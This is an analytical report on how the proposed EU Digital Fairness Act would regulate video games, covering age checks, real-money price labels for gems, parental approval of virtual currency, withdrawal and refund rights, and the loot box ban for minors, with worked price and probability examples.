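The German industry association game and the USK have both warned that the KIDS Act could have unintended consequences for the protection of minors. The USK considers the German standard to be under threat and has proposed changes, according to Steininger (2026), in *Game and USK Warn Against Weakening of Youth Protection*.

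The two proposals would affect each other even where neither refers to the other. If the KIDS Act led a game to check ages, its publisher would know with reasonable certainty which players are minors and have to apply the Digital Fairness Act's rules to all of them. The 15-year-old in the shooter could no longer avoid those rules by entering 1990 as a birth year. If the KIDS Act failed or came into force after the Digital Fairness Act, publishers would have to rely on what they already knew about their players' ages.

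Age checks would also reduce privacy, mostly for adults, whom the rules are not meant to protect. To stop a child from buying a loot box, a company might have to ask every adult player for proof of age, and a company that stores copies of identity cards is an attractive target for hackers. In a position paper on the planned law, game (2026) opposed blanket bans and across-the-board age verification. It wanted the EU to strengthen parental controls, PEGI, the USK and the International Age Rating Coalition, which supplies ratings for digital stores.

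One reply is that the Digital Fairness Act does not itself require age checks, but publishers that want to keep their adult customers would still be under commercial pressure to use them. A stronger reply is that players can prove their age without revealing their identity. In July 2025 the Commission released a prototype app that lets people show they are over 18 without giving their name or date of birth. An app store or console maker could also check a player's age once and pass only the result to each game, so the player would not have to repeat the check. Whether this satisfies the objection depends on how many players have such an app and whether they trust it.

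### The same rules at 6 and at 17

The association game also objects that the Act would impose the same bans for 6- and 17-year-olds. Its press release on the day of the proposal accused the Commission of upending established systems for protecting minors. PEGI and the USK assume that a teenager can cope with things that a small child cannot, so both distinguish several age groups below 18, whereas the Act would have only one.

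Contract law offers some support for this objection. In Germany, children under seven cannot make contracts, while older minors can buy things with their pocket money. Under the Act, a 17-year-old with a weekend job could not spend her wages on a card pack, though she could buy a cinema ticket at twice the price.

The objection that the Act would treat all minors alike is weaker for virtual currency, because parents could take their child's age into account. A mother could approve gems for a 17-year-old and refuse them for his six-year-old sister. She would have no such choice over loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases, where the Act would treat both children the same.

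A graduated system would also make the privacy problem worse. With a single age limit at 18, a game only has to check whether a player is an adult. With further limits at 12 and 16, it would have to place each player in one of four age groups, and children of 12 rarely have an identity document or bank account to prove their age. It is therefore hard to satisfy the industry's objections to both equal treatment and widespread age checks, unless games rely on parents to enter the right age in a child's account. Consoles already work that way, and Video Games Europe and the EGDF describe such parental controls as protections "that already work" in their joint statement, quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026).

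The consumer group BEUC asked for a ban on paid loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases for players of all ages, because it regards them as a gateway from gaming to gambling. On that view, the risk doesn't end at 18, so the rules should cover 17-year-olds and adults alike. The industry's argument is stronger if the main danger is that small children don't understand what a purchase costs, since most 17-year-olds do.

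## Showing the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency

The price rule in Article 14 would apply to players of every age. If a game sells an item for paid virtual currency, the shop would also have to show the item's "real-money value (or estimated value)", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's analysis of the published text. An outfit that costs 800 gems would also need a figure in euros, or in whatever money the player uses to buy gems.

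According to Petrov, when an item has no direct value in money, publishers would calculate one from the full amount the player paid for the currency, ignoring bulk bonuses and promotions. An item presumably has a direct value if the shop also sells it for euros. Petrov adds that the rule doesn't cover loyalty points. The blog mentions neither the calculation method nor the exclusion of loyalty points, so both rest on Petrov's account.

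### Which currencies need a price

The duty applies only to currencies that players can buy. A game whose coins can only be earned by winning matches could still price items in coins alone.

Neither Petrov nor the blog quotes the Act's definition of virtual currency. The national authorities' 2025 principles contain a detailed definition, which may have served as a model. According to Reed Smith, the authorities treat an in-game currency as a digital representation of real monetary value if its only or main purpose is to pay for things, including other in-game currencies.

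Gems that can only buy outfits clearly meet that definition. Wood in a building game is harder to classify, because players might buy it with real money and use most of it for walls but trade some for decorations. Since building is its main use, wood would probably count as an ordinary game item, and the decorations would not need a price in euros. This test gives publishers some reason to add a second use for their gems, but they would have to persuade an authority that the new use was more than secondary.

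The exclusion of loyalty points makes sense for schemes such as supermarket cards, where customers collect points by buying other things and never buy the points themselves. In a game, however, a publisher that now adds 800 bonus gems to a large pack could instead add 800 "club points", which players spend in a separate shop with no prices in euros. Neither account reproduces the wording that would determine whether those points are still a loyalty scheme or a paid currency under another name.

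### From gems to euros

Suppose a shop sells 500 gems for €4.99. It also sells a larger pack for €19.99, with 2,000 gems and 800 bonus gems. An outfit costs 1,200 gems. These invented prices give four possible answers to what the outfit costs:

| Method | Calculation | Price of the outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Small-pack rate | 1,200 × €4.99 ÷ 500 | €11.98 |
| Large-pack rate, with bonus gems | 1,200 × €19.99 ÷ 2,800 | €8.57 |
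| Large-pack rate, without bonus gems | 1,200 × €19.99 ÷ 2,000 | €11.99 |
| Enough small packs to buy it | 3 × €4.99 | €14.97 |

As Petrov describes the method, the label would show €11.98 or €11.99, depending on which pack the publisher used to calculate it. It would not show €8.57, because that figure includes the bonus gems.

A player with no gems cannot buy the outfit for €11.98. Three small packs cost €14.97 and leave 300 gems over, worth €2.99 at the same rate. The large pack costs €19.99 and leaves 1,600. The label would understate both payments. It would overstate the cost for a player who regularly buys large packs and uses every gem, since that player pays €8.57 for the outfit.

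"The full amount the player paid" probably does not mean €14.97, because that sum depends on how many gems the player already has. Someone with 1,000 needs only one more pack, at €4.99. A label on that basis would usefully show what the player must spend now, but not the value of the outfit.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation depends on the shop calling the 800 extra gems a bonus. If the shop sold the same pack as "2,800 gems", a publisher might claim that there was no bonus to exclude and list the outfit at €8.57. Petrov explains the method as a way to stop discounted bundles from obscuring an item's price, which suggests that it is meant to exclude ordinary volume discounts too. The listed price would then return to the small-pack rate. If the final text named the smallest regular pack as the reference, publishers would gain little by relabelling the bonus.

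### Earned gems, mixed balances and other hard cases

Osborne Clarke points out that players can often get the same currency by paying or by playing. A player who earned 1,200 gems from a month of daily quests would presumably still see a price of €11.98 on the outfit. The price reflects what she gives up by spending the gems, since she will have to earn or buy more for the next outfit, though she might find it odd because she paid nothing.

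The industry calls currency that players can buy "hard" and currency they can only earn "soft". Article 14 would not require a real-money price for items sold in soft currency, but other consumer law may still apply to them. Bird & Bird's *Regulatory spotlight* gives the example of a player who gets an item by signing up for marketing messages. The player provides personal data in exchange, and the publisher has to supply an item that matches its description and keep it working.

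A price based on what each player paid would become unmanageable when a balance mixes gems acquired at different rates. If a player buys the small pack and then the large one, she has paid €24.98 for 3,300 gems. The outfit costs her €9.08 at the average rate, or €9.99 if the game assumes that she spends her oldest gems first. If the tutorial also gave her 200 gems, both figures change. A publisher could do these calculations, but two friends looking at the same outfit would see different prices without knowing why.

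The national authorities wanted the same price shown to everyone, including players who hold some free currency. Leaving out the bonuses makes that much easier, because both packs in the example then give almost the same rate. The phrase "the full amount the player paid" could still mean either what the individual player paid or the normal price of a pack.

A shop that prices an item in several virtual currencies needs to convert them into one before calculating the price in euros. In Lo and Mora's example, a sword costs 105 Gold Coins plus Silver worth another 25, which comes to €14.44 at the rate of the smallest pack. But players can also win Silver by fighting monsters, and someone who had won all the Silver would need only the 105 Gold Coins, worth €11.67. If earned currency is valued the same as bought currency, the label should show €14.44 whether the player won the Silver or bought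 it.

The rule would also have to cover a currency that players cannot buy directly but can get in exchange for one they bought. Otherwise a publisher could sell gems for euros, let players swap them for crystals, and price the whole shop in crystals.

In Lo and Mora's example, a customer with a budget of €20 spends €25 to buy the sword and a suit of armour, which cost 130 Gold Coins each. If each item had been labelled €14.44, the labels would have added up to €28.88. That overstates what the customer paid, because part of the currency came from a cheaper pack. The labels would still have shown, before the first purchase, that €20 was not enough for both items.

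Virtual currency prices also vary by country and by store. Petrov reports that the label would use the real currency players pay in, so a Polish player would see złoty. BEUC's 2024 legal assessment had also asked for the equivalent in local currency. This leaves open what a player should see after buying gems in Warsaw and moving to Berlin. Even within one country, a publisher might charge €4.99 for 500 gems in an app store and €4.49 on its own website. The outfit would then cost €11.98 or €10.78, and the publisher could call the website price a promotion and leave it out when calculating the label.

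When the shop cuts the outfit from 1,200 gems to 900, the label falls to €8.98. A discount on the gems would not change the label. If the small pack is half price for a weekend, the label would stay at €11.98 even though players are buying gems at half the usual rate. That is tolerable for a weekend, but if the pack were "half price" all year, the label would show a price that nobody pays and make the outfit look like a bargain. An authority might then treat the label as misleading.

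Gifted currency can follow the same rule as earned currency. A player who receives 500 gems as compensation for a server failure has paid nothing for them, and neither has a player who buys them with a gift card from a relative, although the relative has paid. If the publisher shows one uniform price, it doesn't have to trace where each player's gems came from. The blog's account of the rule also uses the word "estimated", which probably helps because it suggests that a publisher would not have to reconstruct each player's history to the cent.

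### Packs that do not match the prices

Article 14, as Petrov and the blog describe it, would not limit the size of currency packs, so the advice against mismatched packs in the CPC Network's *Key Principles on Virtual Currencies* (2025) would remain non-binding.

A player may have to pay much more than the price on an item's label. If the outfit cost 501 gems, its label would be €5.00, but a player with an empty balance would have to buy two 500-gem packs for €9.98. A player who buys only small packs, and no more than necessary, always has less than a full pack left over. That is at most 499 gems, or €4.98, with packs of 500, and less than a euro's worth with packs of 100 at the same rate. A rule limiting the size of the smallest pack would therefore deal with most of the problem without requiring a separate pack for every item.

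With a euro price on each item, players would not have to work out its cost from currency packs sold at different rates, but they would still have currency left over. Euro prices would therefore not address BEUC's complaint, summarised in Servant Volquin's *Video games. Will the European Commission ban virtual currencies?* (2026), that leftover currency leads players to buy again.

Servant Volquin also sets out a defence of mismatched packs. Phone companies sell fixed top-ups that leave customers with credit they struggle to use, and arcades, launderettes and festivals have similar systems. A ban could interfere with the freedom to set prices, which derives from the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

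The comparison with other businesses is only partly convincing. A launderette usually has one or two prices that rarely change, so a regular customer can learn how many tokens to buy. A game publisher sets both the pack sizes and the shop prices, and can change the shop every day. The legal argument is more serious, and the price label might strengthen it, because a publisher could tell a court that players now know what things cost and a limit on packs is no longer necessary. BEUC could answer that a player who knows the outfit is worth €11.98 still has to pay €14.97 for it.

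Freshfields' *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act* (2025) describes currency packs as popular with both players and developers, and warns that restrictions could reduce choice. This may well be true of the large pack, which offers a real discount to people who play a lot. The argument is less persuasive for a shop with no pack near 1,200 gems. A publisher could add an exact-amount option and keep the discount on the large pack, which would give players more choice.

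### Whether virtual prices change what people spend

Consumer groups argue that players spend more when they pay in a virtual currency such as gems because they lose track of how much real money they are spending. The few experiments on this have had mixed results.

In one online experiment, 753 participants in the UK each started with £1 and saw a series of simplified loot boxes that might contain another £1 or nothing. For some boxes they knew the exact odds, and for others only that a prize was, for example, "rare". For each of 16 boxes, they stated the highest price they would pay to open it. At the end, the researchers picked one box and drew a price for it at random. Participants whose stated maximum was at least that high paid the drawn price and opened the box, and the others kept their money. Under this procedure, nobody gains by overstating or understating what a box is worth to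 them.

The groups differed only in the money they used. One had pounds, and another had tokens worth £1 each. People with tokens offered more for the boxes, by about 4 pence when the prize was £1. Their average offer was higher for all 16 boxes, so the result is unlikely to be chance. A token had the same value and the same number on it as a pound, so the difference seems to come from the change of currency alone. The researchers suggested that paying in tokens is less painful than paying in pounds, but did not test that explanation.

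The result that best fits real games is less helpful to consumer groups. A third group had tokens worth a penny each. They offered about 4 pence less than participants with one-pound tokens, and their offers did not differ significantly from those of people who used pounds. Games tend to have similar rates. In the example above, 500 gems for €4.99 is about 100 gems per euro. A price of 1,200 looks high, which seems to make people more careful and may cancel out the effect of the virtual currency.

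The experiment also tested awkward exchange rates, which complaints about in-game currencies often mention. Two smaller groups had 93 or 107 tokens to the pound. They converted their winnings less accurately than the others, but their average offers did not differ significantly from those of people with 100 tokens to the pound.

The setup also differed considerably from a game shop. The prize was money, so participants knew exactly what a win was worth, whereas the value of an in-game hat to a player can't be stated precisely. Participants did not have to buy currency in packs and had none left over. The researchers had also told everyone the exchange rate, which is roughly the information a euro label would provide. The experiment therefore cannot show how people behave when they don't know the rate, which is the situation the rule is meant to remedy. The researchers supported regulation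 of virtual currencies but hesitated to call them an unfair practice.

Earlier findings are inconclusive. In 2018, Salminen, Järvelä and Ravaja compared euro and virtual-currency prices in scenarios from free-to-play games and found no significant difference in people's intention to buy. Their sample was small, and participants were not spending real money. Outside games, Reinstein and Riener found in 2012 that people gave more to others when the money was virtual rather than physical. In a 2015 auction experiment, Drichoutis, Lusk and Nayga changed the exchange rate between cash and experimental currency and found no significant effect on bids.

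No study appears to have compared spending in a live game before and after the publisher added real-money price labels. That would be the most useful evidence, and publishers could collect it fairly easily by showing the labels to only half their players. The labels might reduce spending by reminding players that gems cost money. They might also have no effect, or increase spending if €11.98 looks smaller than 1,200 gems.

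The case for the label does not depend entirely on whether it reduces spending. Shops have to show prices whether or not customers then buy less, and a player may want to know what an item costs in real money. But the evidence is too limited to forecast how much money the rule would save. The label's design could also matter, since a small grey figure under a bright gem price might comply with the rule and change very little. The consumer groups' 2024 assessment recommended behavioural research on the format and timing of the euro equivalent, so that players, especially the youngest, would notice and understand it.

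### Objections to the label

Several of the industry's objections date from 2025, when companies could respond only to the national authorities' principles and the Commission's consultation, and some don't match the proposal well. In PocketGamer.biz's *The games industry should absolutely be sitting up and paying attention*, Martine Spaans, owner of the games company Tamalaki, and John Wright, chief executive of the studio Turborilla, shared the European Games Developer Federation's fear that every use of a currency would involve contracts and pop-ups. As the blog and Petrov describe it, the price rule requires a figure beside the item but doesn't require an extra click.

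In the same article, Celia Pontin, a policy consultant and former regulator, argued that the EU could force games to display prices that make no sense for them while preventing developers from using better methods. Pontin added that some developers might find the technical changes too expensive or impossible. Freshfields also expected publishers to redesign their shops and thought that showing the correct value at all times could affect game design.

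The cost to publishers depends a good deal on how exact the figure has to be. With one standard rate per country, a publisher only has to multiply the item's price by that rate and find room on the screen for the result. If the figure had to reflect every player's purchases, bonuses and refunds, Pontin's warning would be justified, particularly for a small studio with an old game. The permission to estimate suggests that a standard rate would be enough. A player can still learn from an estimate made by a known method whether an outfit costs about €2 or about €12, which partly answers the objection from Supercell's chief executive, Ilkka Paananen, that any euro figure would be a guess. But Paananen is right that the figure could be well off for heavy buyers of discounted packs, by 40% in the example above.

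The older dispute over whether exchanging gems for an outfit is a purchase matters less here. Osborne Clarke sees no explicit duty under current law to show the value of such an exchange in money, but the Act would create one. A label showing that value can also be useful to players however the law classifies the gems.

Mundo Gamer's *European Union targets virtual currencies in act that could impact gaming revenue* lists two further worries raised before the proposal: the work of adding euro equivalents, and unfair competition from developers outside the EU. The second should be less of a problem than it sounds, at least in principle, because according to Petrov the Act would also bind companies based elsewhere if they sell to players in the EU. A studio in Seoul would therefore need the same labels as one in Helsinki, though enforcing this against a small foreign publisher might be difficult.

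In September 2025 the trade body Video Games Europe warned that vague definitions could "pave the way for a ban on in-game currencies". Article 14 contains no such ban for adults, but some consumer groups want one. The Norwegian Consumer Council suggested it as a possible solution in *Getting Played* (2024), and BEUC has since asked for it. If publishers had to sell items directly for euros, players would have no exchange rate to calculate and no leftover currency.

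Not everyone in the industry opposes clearer prices. Matej Lancaric, a marketing consultant, told PocketGamer.biz that the plans showed a misunderstanding of free-to-play games, but he counted knowing what items cost in real currency among the benefits for players. He objected to a ban on bundles because developers would lose the ability to "build perceived value". Consumer groups could quote that in support of their own case, since they object to the gap between what a pack seems to be worth and what it costs.

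## Parental approval and refunds for paid virtual currency

Article 14 would also turn off paid virtual currency for minors until a parent or guardian approves it. At present, a parent who wants to stop a child from buying gems usually has to find the right setting.

According to Servant Volquin, 78% of participants in the Commission's 2025 consultation supported switching off addictive game features for minors by default, with parents able to turn them back on. But the question did not specify which features, so the result does not measure support for restricting virtual currency in particular.

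### From the locked shop to the first purchase

Suppose a twelve-year-old installs a game and enters her real date of birth. In the shop, she finds a hat for 500 gems, with the price of €4.99 beside it. When she tries to buy gems, she sees a message that a parent has to approve this first, so she sends a request. Her father approves it on his phone. The currency packs then appear in her shop, and she buys 500 gems with the card on the family account and exchanges them for the hat.

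Under Article 14, as summarised by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the publisher would design most of this process. In its request, the publisher could tell the father what gems cost and what his daughter could do with them, or just ask him to "unlock the full shop".

The publisher would also have to carefully word what the child sees when requesting approval, because the Act would keep the existing ban on advertising that urges children to persuade adults to buy things for them. A neutral button for requesting approval should be acceptable, but "Ask Dad for gems before the hat is gone!" probably would not be.

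The default covers only purchases of virtual currency. If the shop sold the same hat directly for €4.99, Article 14 would not require the father's approval. A publisher could therefore avoid the approval step by dropping gems for younger players and selling in euros. The children would see clearer prices, but their parents would lose the control the rule was meant to give them.

### Gems the child already has

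According to Petrov, GamesIndustry.biz pointed out that it is unclear whether switching off a currency would only stop new purchases or also block a player from spending an existing balance. Many children would already have a balance when the rule took effect. For example, a fourteen-year-old might have 3,000 gems from a birthday gift card, and their father might never have heard of the game.

If the rule blocked only purchases, a child could still spend gems that had already been paid for. A practical argument for this reading is that freezing those gems would not save the family any money. But the leaked draft, as quoted by Mobilegamer.biz, requires the currencies themselves to be "disabled by default", which suggests that a child could not use them at all. There is also a reason to block their use, since leftover gems can lead a child to ask for another pack.

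The stricter reading would restrict even the gems that children earn by playing, if the game also sells them. A child who earned 500 gems from daily quests could not spend them without parental approval, although nobody had paid for them. Publishers could solve this problem by giving children a separate currency that cannot be bought, but they would have to rebuild part of the game.

Gift cards also complicate the narrower reading. If a child buys a card for 1,000 gems in a supermarket with pocket money, the purchase takes place outside the game, so the rule would achieve little unless redeeming the code also counted as a purchase. The final text could settle most of this by stating whether a child needs approval to buy currency, redeem a code, or spend a balance.

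### How long an approval lasts

Parental approval could cover one pack, a month of purchases or everything until the child turns 18. The word "activated" in the blog's summary suggests that approval stays in force once given, and neither the blog nor Petrov mentions a time limit or a maximum amount. On that reading, a father who approved a €4.99 pack would also have approved a €99.99 pack his daughter bought later.

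In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint over purchases that children had made in apps. After a parent entered a password to approve one purchase, Apple's store allowed further purchases for 15 minutes without requiring the password again, and the FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents this. One mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*.

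Asking for approval every time would prevent this, but a parent who receives ten requests a week for small amounts may start to approve them without reading them. A monthly limit would probably work better for most families, since the parent decides once and the possible loss stays small. The Act would allow publishers to offer such a limit, but nothing in the published accounts of Article 14 suggests that it would require them to.

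Parents may also change their minds. A mother who approved gems for the summer holidays would expect to be able to switch them off when school starts. That would again raise the question of what happens to unspent gems, this time ones bought with her permission.

### Who checks that the parent is a parent

If a publisher asks for parental approval by email, a twelve-year-old can create a second address and approve her own request. Asking for a payment card would make this harder, but a card shows only that someone has access to a bank account, and many children know where their parents keep their cards. An identity document can prove that someone is an adult without proving that they are the child's parent. A strict check of the relationship would be particularly difficult for foster carers, grandparents and parents whose surname differs from the child's.

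Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required parental consent when an online service relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16. Member states can lower that age to as low as 13. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify that the person consenting has parental responsibility, taking available technology into account. A similar standard would suit Article 14, because a publisher could then use a light check for a €5 spending limit and a stricter one for unlimited spending.

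Publishers could not always reuse parental consent obtained under the GDPR. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the GDPR requires parental consent only if the service relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. A game that uses a player's data because it needs the data to run the account may never have contacted a parent. The age limits also differ, so a 16-year-old can agree to data processing without a parent but would need a parent's approval to buy virtual currency.

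It is also unclear which company should run the check. In a mobile game, the publisher sets the price of the gems and delivers them, but Apple or Google usually takes the payment. On a console, Sony, Microsoft or Nintendo takes it. These companies often know which adult manages a child's account, which the publisher often does not know. Servant Volquin notes that the national authorities' 2025 principles encouraged parental controls on the distribution platform as well as in the game.

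The Act's new duties apply to traders, so the publisher would presumably be responsible for keeping its currency switched off. It could ask the app store to collect the approval, but the store would have to tell it that a parent had agreed. If the store made a mistake, an authority would have to decide whether the publisher had broken the rule by relying on the store. Article 11 would explicitly require brands to make sure that the influencers they use comply, but the blog's summary of Article 14 contains no similar provision for stores.

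App stores have separate duties as online platforms under the Digital Services Act. In 2025 the Commission adopted guidelines on protecting minors on such platforms, which cover default settings, tools for guardians, virtual currencies and in-app purchases, according to a European Parliament document (2026). The guidelines do not cover games that are not online platforms, such as a puzzle game in which users share no content with each other.

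The work is harder to divide when a game runs on several devices. If a child plays the same game on a console and a phone, with one balance for both, her mother might approve a purchase of gems on the console and refuse one on the phone. The publisher is the only company that sees both decisions, so it would have to decide which one applies.

### What consoles and app stores already offer

Apple's Ask to Buy feature sends a parent a request when a child tries to buy something in the App Store or in an app. Google has a similar system for purchases through its Play store. On PlayStation, a parent can set a monthly spending limit for a child's account. With these controls, the parent knows whether the approval covers one purchase or a month's budget, which is one of the questions Article 14 leaves open.

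These controls also have gaps. They apply when real money enters the store, so a parent who has approved a pack of 1,200 gems doesn't get another request when the child spends them. A store also can't stop purchases on the publisher's own website. Most importantly, the store has to know that the account belongs to a child. If a boy plays on his father's tablet while logged in as his father, the store treats him as an adult. Article 14 would not help him in a game for a general audience, because the publisher would have no better information than the store.

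Surveys suggest that many parents do not use the controls they have. The Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit whose members include large technology companies, commissioned an Ipsos survey of US parents in 2025. About half said they used parental controls on their child's tablet, but only about a third said they did so on a games console.

Ipsos has also surveyed European parents for the trade body now called Video Games Europe, with more reassuring results. Most said their children spent nothing inside games. Among parents whose children did spend, nearly all said they supervised it, and the average spending they reported was in the tens of euros a month.

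The two sets of results can both be right, since parents can supervise spending through an agreement with their child, without using console settings. But parents can only report the spending they know about. *Gaming the System* (2019), a report by the Children's Commissioner for England, a public body, drew instead on interviews with 29 children aged 10 to 16, some of whom had spent hundreds of pounds in a year. That sample is far too small to give an average, but it shows that the industry's average can hide some large sums.

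The low use of parental controls matters more for the default-off rule than the average amount spent. If two thirds of parents do not change a console's settings, a protective default would reach many families that an optional control misses. It would inconvenience parents who are content with an informal agreement, but approving the currency would take them only a minute or two.

### The 14-day right to return unspent gems

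A parent who approves a purchase and regrets it may be able to use the 14-day right of withdrawal without giving a reason. But buyers of digital content can waive that right in return for immediate delivery, and game publishers commonly make players do so when they buy currency, according to Servant Volquin.

The national authorities do not regard currency as digital content, which would make the waiver ineffective for gems that the player hasn't spent. They did not say what currency is instead. Servant Volquin thinks their reasoning suggests that currency is a digital service, because a customer who cancels a service partway through pays only for the part already used.

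In the example from the price rule, a player buys 2,800 gems for €19.99, including 800 bonus gems, spends 1,200 on an outfit and returns the other 1,600. If the publisher refunds the price in proportion to the gems returned, the player gets €11.42 back and has paid €8.57 for the outfit. The outfit would cost €11.98 at the small pack's rate, so the player keeps the bulk discount despite returning most of the gems.

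Servant Volquin expects this to significantly affect how publishers sell currency, since a discount on large packs makes little sense if players can return what they don't use. A publisher might respond by charging for the outfit at the small pack's rate and refunding only €8.01. That seems fairer to the publisher, but the player would have to know about this method before buying.

Some developers think the period itself is too long. Shokrizade, in *110C. How to Come into Compliance with EU Virtual Currency Rules*, called the condition potentially "ruinous" for developers and compared the two weeks with the two-hour refund window that the PC games store Steam used to offer. The objection is weaker for unspent gems, which have given the player no advantage and cost the publisher almost nothing to create, than it would be for items. If players could return items, somebody could use a powerful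 sword for 13 days and then ask for the money back.

Since 19 June 2026, EU online traders have had to provide an easily accessible withdrawal button under a new Article 11a of the Consumer Rights Directive, as CGI's *Consumer Protection* explains. The button must be available for the whole withdrawal period, and the trader must confirm a withdrawal without undue delay, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. A game shop needs such a button for unspent gems if the authorities are right about currency, but if the publishers are right, a player who has accepted the waiver no longer has a right of withdrawal.

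A publisher that relies on an ineffective waiver of the right of withdrawal could face claims long after the 14-day withdrawal period. The directive extends that period by up to 12 months when a trader fails to inform a consumer about the right, and a player could argue that the publisher had not given the correct information.

In March 2026 BEUC asked the EU to clarify that the 14-day right of withdrawal covers all in-app purchases. Article 14 would not do this, at least as the blog summarises it. The right comes from the Consumer Rights Directive, which a companion directive, COM(2026) 1110, would amend. The Commission says these targeted amendments reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection. Given that aim, consumer groups have little reason to expect a new right to return gems, and it remains unclear whether gems are digital content.

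Unlike the Act, the companion directive would take effect only once member states write it into national law. Parliament could use either proposal to settle how the right of withdrawal applies to gems, but the companion directive seems the more natural choice because it already amends the law that contains the right.

### Purchases without permission

The largest documented refund for unauthorised purchases of game currency involved *Fortnite*. The FTC alleged that until 2018 Epic Games let children buy V-Bucks without any action by the parent or cardholder, and that it locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. By June 2025 the FTC had sent out nearly $200 million in about 1.6 million payments, a little over $120 each on average. Some of the money went to players who had bought items by accident,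 so the average does not measure what children spent.

In the EU, whether a parent gets a refund depends largely on national contract law and on how the child paid. In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a mother did not have to pay €1,253.95 for calls made by her 13-year-old son, because she had not authorised the payments. He had called a premium-rate number 21 times from the family's landline to buy credits for a game that was free to start.

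Parental approval under Article 14 could make such disputes easier to resolve, though not always in the parent's favour. If a publisher sold gems to a player it knew was a minor without parental approval, it would have broken the Act, and the family could rely on the remedies for unfair practices. If the father had approved the currency once, the publisher would point to that approval when he complained about the next 20 purchases. The father's chance of a refund would depend on what he had approved, which is a good reason for the final text to require a clear limit on each approval.

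The 14-day right would not help much with these purchases. Children usually spend gems soon after buying them, and a parent who checks the card statement once a month may not see the charge until the 14 days have passed.

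## The loot box ban for minors and the odds and off switch for adults

Article 15 would ban traders from offering "paid-for variable reward systems" to minors, with no parental exception like the one for gems. For adults, it would require published odds and an off switch.

### What counts as a paid-for variable reward system

Evans (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* that the published text defines these systems as virtual items offering random rewards. Petrov lists loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs as examples. The word "virtual" excludes physical products such as packets of football stickers, although a child who buys one is also paying for a random reward.

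Most players pay for boxes with gems, not directly with euros. "Paid-for" presumably covers both, since any publisher could otherwise avoid the rule by selling gems first. It is less clear whether it covers boxes bought with gems that the player earned. A fifteen-year-old might get 500 gems from daily quests and spend them on a box for which a friend, who bought the gems, paid €4.99. The publisher could try to track which gems each player bought, but it would be simpler to treat any box that the shop sells for a paid currency as paid-for, and to sell minors boxes only for a currency that they cannot buy. *EA Sports FC* already has two currencies, coins that players earn and points that they buy, and many of its card packs have a price in both. A version for minors could drop the price in points.

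Loot boxes that a game gives away for logging in or winning a match would probably fall outside the rule, so a child could still open several a day. This exemption hardly affects the protection of children's money, but it matters more to people who worry that random rewards accustom children to gambling, because free boxes have the same flashing lights and near misses as paid ones.

Publishers have also built systems that separate the payment from the random reward. In Valve's shooter *Counter-Strike 2*, players receive locked cases for playing and buy keys to open them. The key is not random and the case is free, but an authority would probably consider the two together. A battle pass with random boxes among its rewards is harder to classify, since the player pays for the pass and may reach the first box weeks later. A hat sold with a "free" box is also harder to classify.

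*EA Sports FC* has also sold preview packs, which show their contents before the player pays, so the purchase itself isn't random. But a player who doesn't like the footballers on offer has to buy the pack or wait before seeing another, so he is paying partly for a look at the next one. The final text could settle whether preview packs count as loot boxes by specifying whether the reward must be unknown when the player pays.

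Read broadly, the definition could cover ordinary role-playing games. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission gave "access to levels with rare rewards" as an example of an uncertain reward, alongside loot boxes and card packs, as quoted by Osborne Clarke. For example, a player might pay for a ticket to a dungeon where one monster in fifty drops a rare sword. The definition could apply because the ticket is a virtual item and the sword is a random reward, though few players would call that a loot box.

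The article may also cover licensed gambling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the Act has no exclusion for gambling and that European Lotteries, an association of lottery operators, wants Parliament and the Council to add one. An online scratch card could be described as a virtual item with a random reward. Gambling law generally keeps minors away from such products already, so the ban would change little there, but the duties to disclose the odds and offer an off switch could be new.

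### How the ban would work in a game

UNICEF Denmark and the Center for Digital Pædagogik surveyed 1,785 Danish children aged 11 to 16 in May 2026 and found that 52% had spent money on loot boxes, according to *Loot Boxes and Gacha Mechanics*, a guide from the influencer marketing company Make Influence. The figure does not show how much they spent or how often. If it is roughly right, the ban would take away something that about half of Danish children that age have bought at least once.

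The leaked draft forbids companies to "offer" loot boxes to minors, which is broader than forbidding sales. Suppose a sixteen-year-old and his adult sister play the same football game, which sells random card packs. The publisher could show the packs in her shop, but it would be safer removing them from his than displaying them with a locked button. He could still open packs he won in matches. If his sister bought a pack and sent it to him as a gift, the publisher would have offered it to an adult, but a minor would get the random reward. The publisher could avoid the question of whether this breaks the ban by blocking such gifts.

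The two of them would also play on unequal terms if the packs contain better footballers. The publisher could match minors only with other minors, which is practical in a popular game but could mean long waits in a small one. It could not sell him the footballers individually, because Article 16 would forbid selling minors an advantage. A game whose boxes contain only outfits could still sell minors the same outfits at fixed prices.

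### What published odds tell a player

Suppose a loot box costs €2.50 and has a 1% chance of containing a particular outfit. The chance of missing the outfit is 0.99 for each box, regardless of what earlier boxes contained, so the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is 0.99ⁿ.

At odds of 1% per box, it takes 100 boxes on average to get the outfit, at a cost of €250. But 37% of players who open 100 boxes still don't have it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), although many people read "1%" as a promise that 100 boxes will be enough. After 200 boxes and €500, 13% are still without it. A player who wants a 90% chance of getting it has to plan for 230 boxes, or €575.

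Almost one in ten players is lucky enough to get the outfit within ten boxes, for €25 or less, and half have it after 69 boxes. The best argument for selling by chance is that some players get an item they could never have bought at €250. But the unlucky players pay for this, and nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in.

Published odds help only if they refer to the item the player wants. According to Mobilegamer.biz's summary, the leaked draft would have required the probability of getting each item, whereas Petrov describes the published proposal as requiring the odds for each type of item. With odds given by type, a shop might state only that 5% of packs contain a "legendary footballer". If there are 50 legendary footballers, all equally likely, the chance of getting one particular striker is 0.1%. At €2.50 a pack, getting him costs €2,500 on average.

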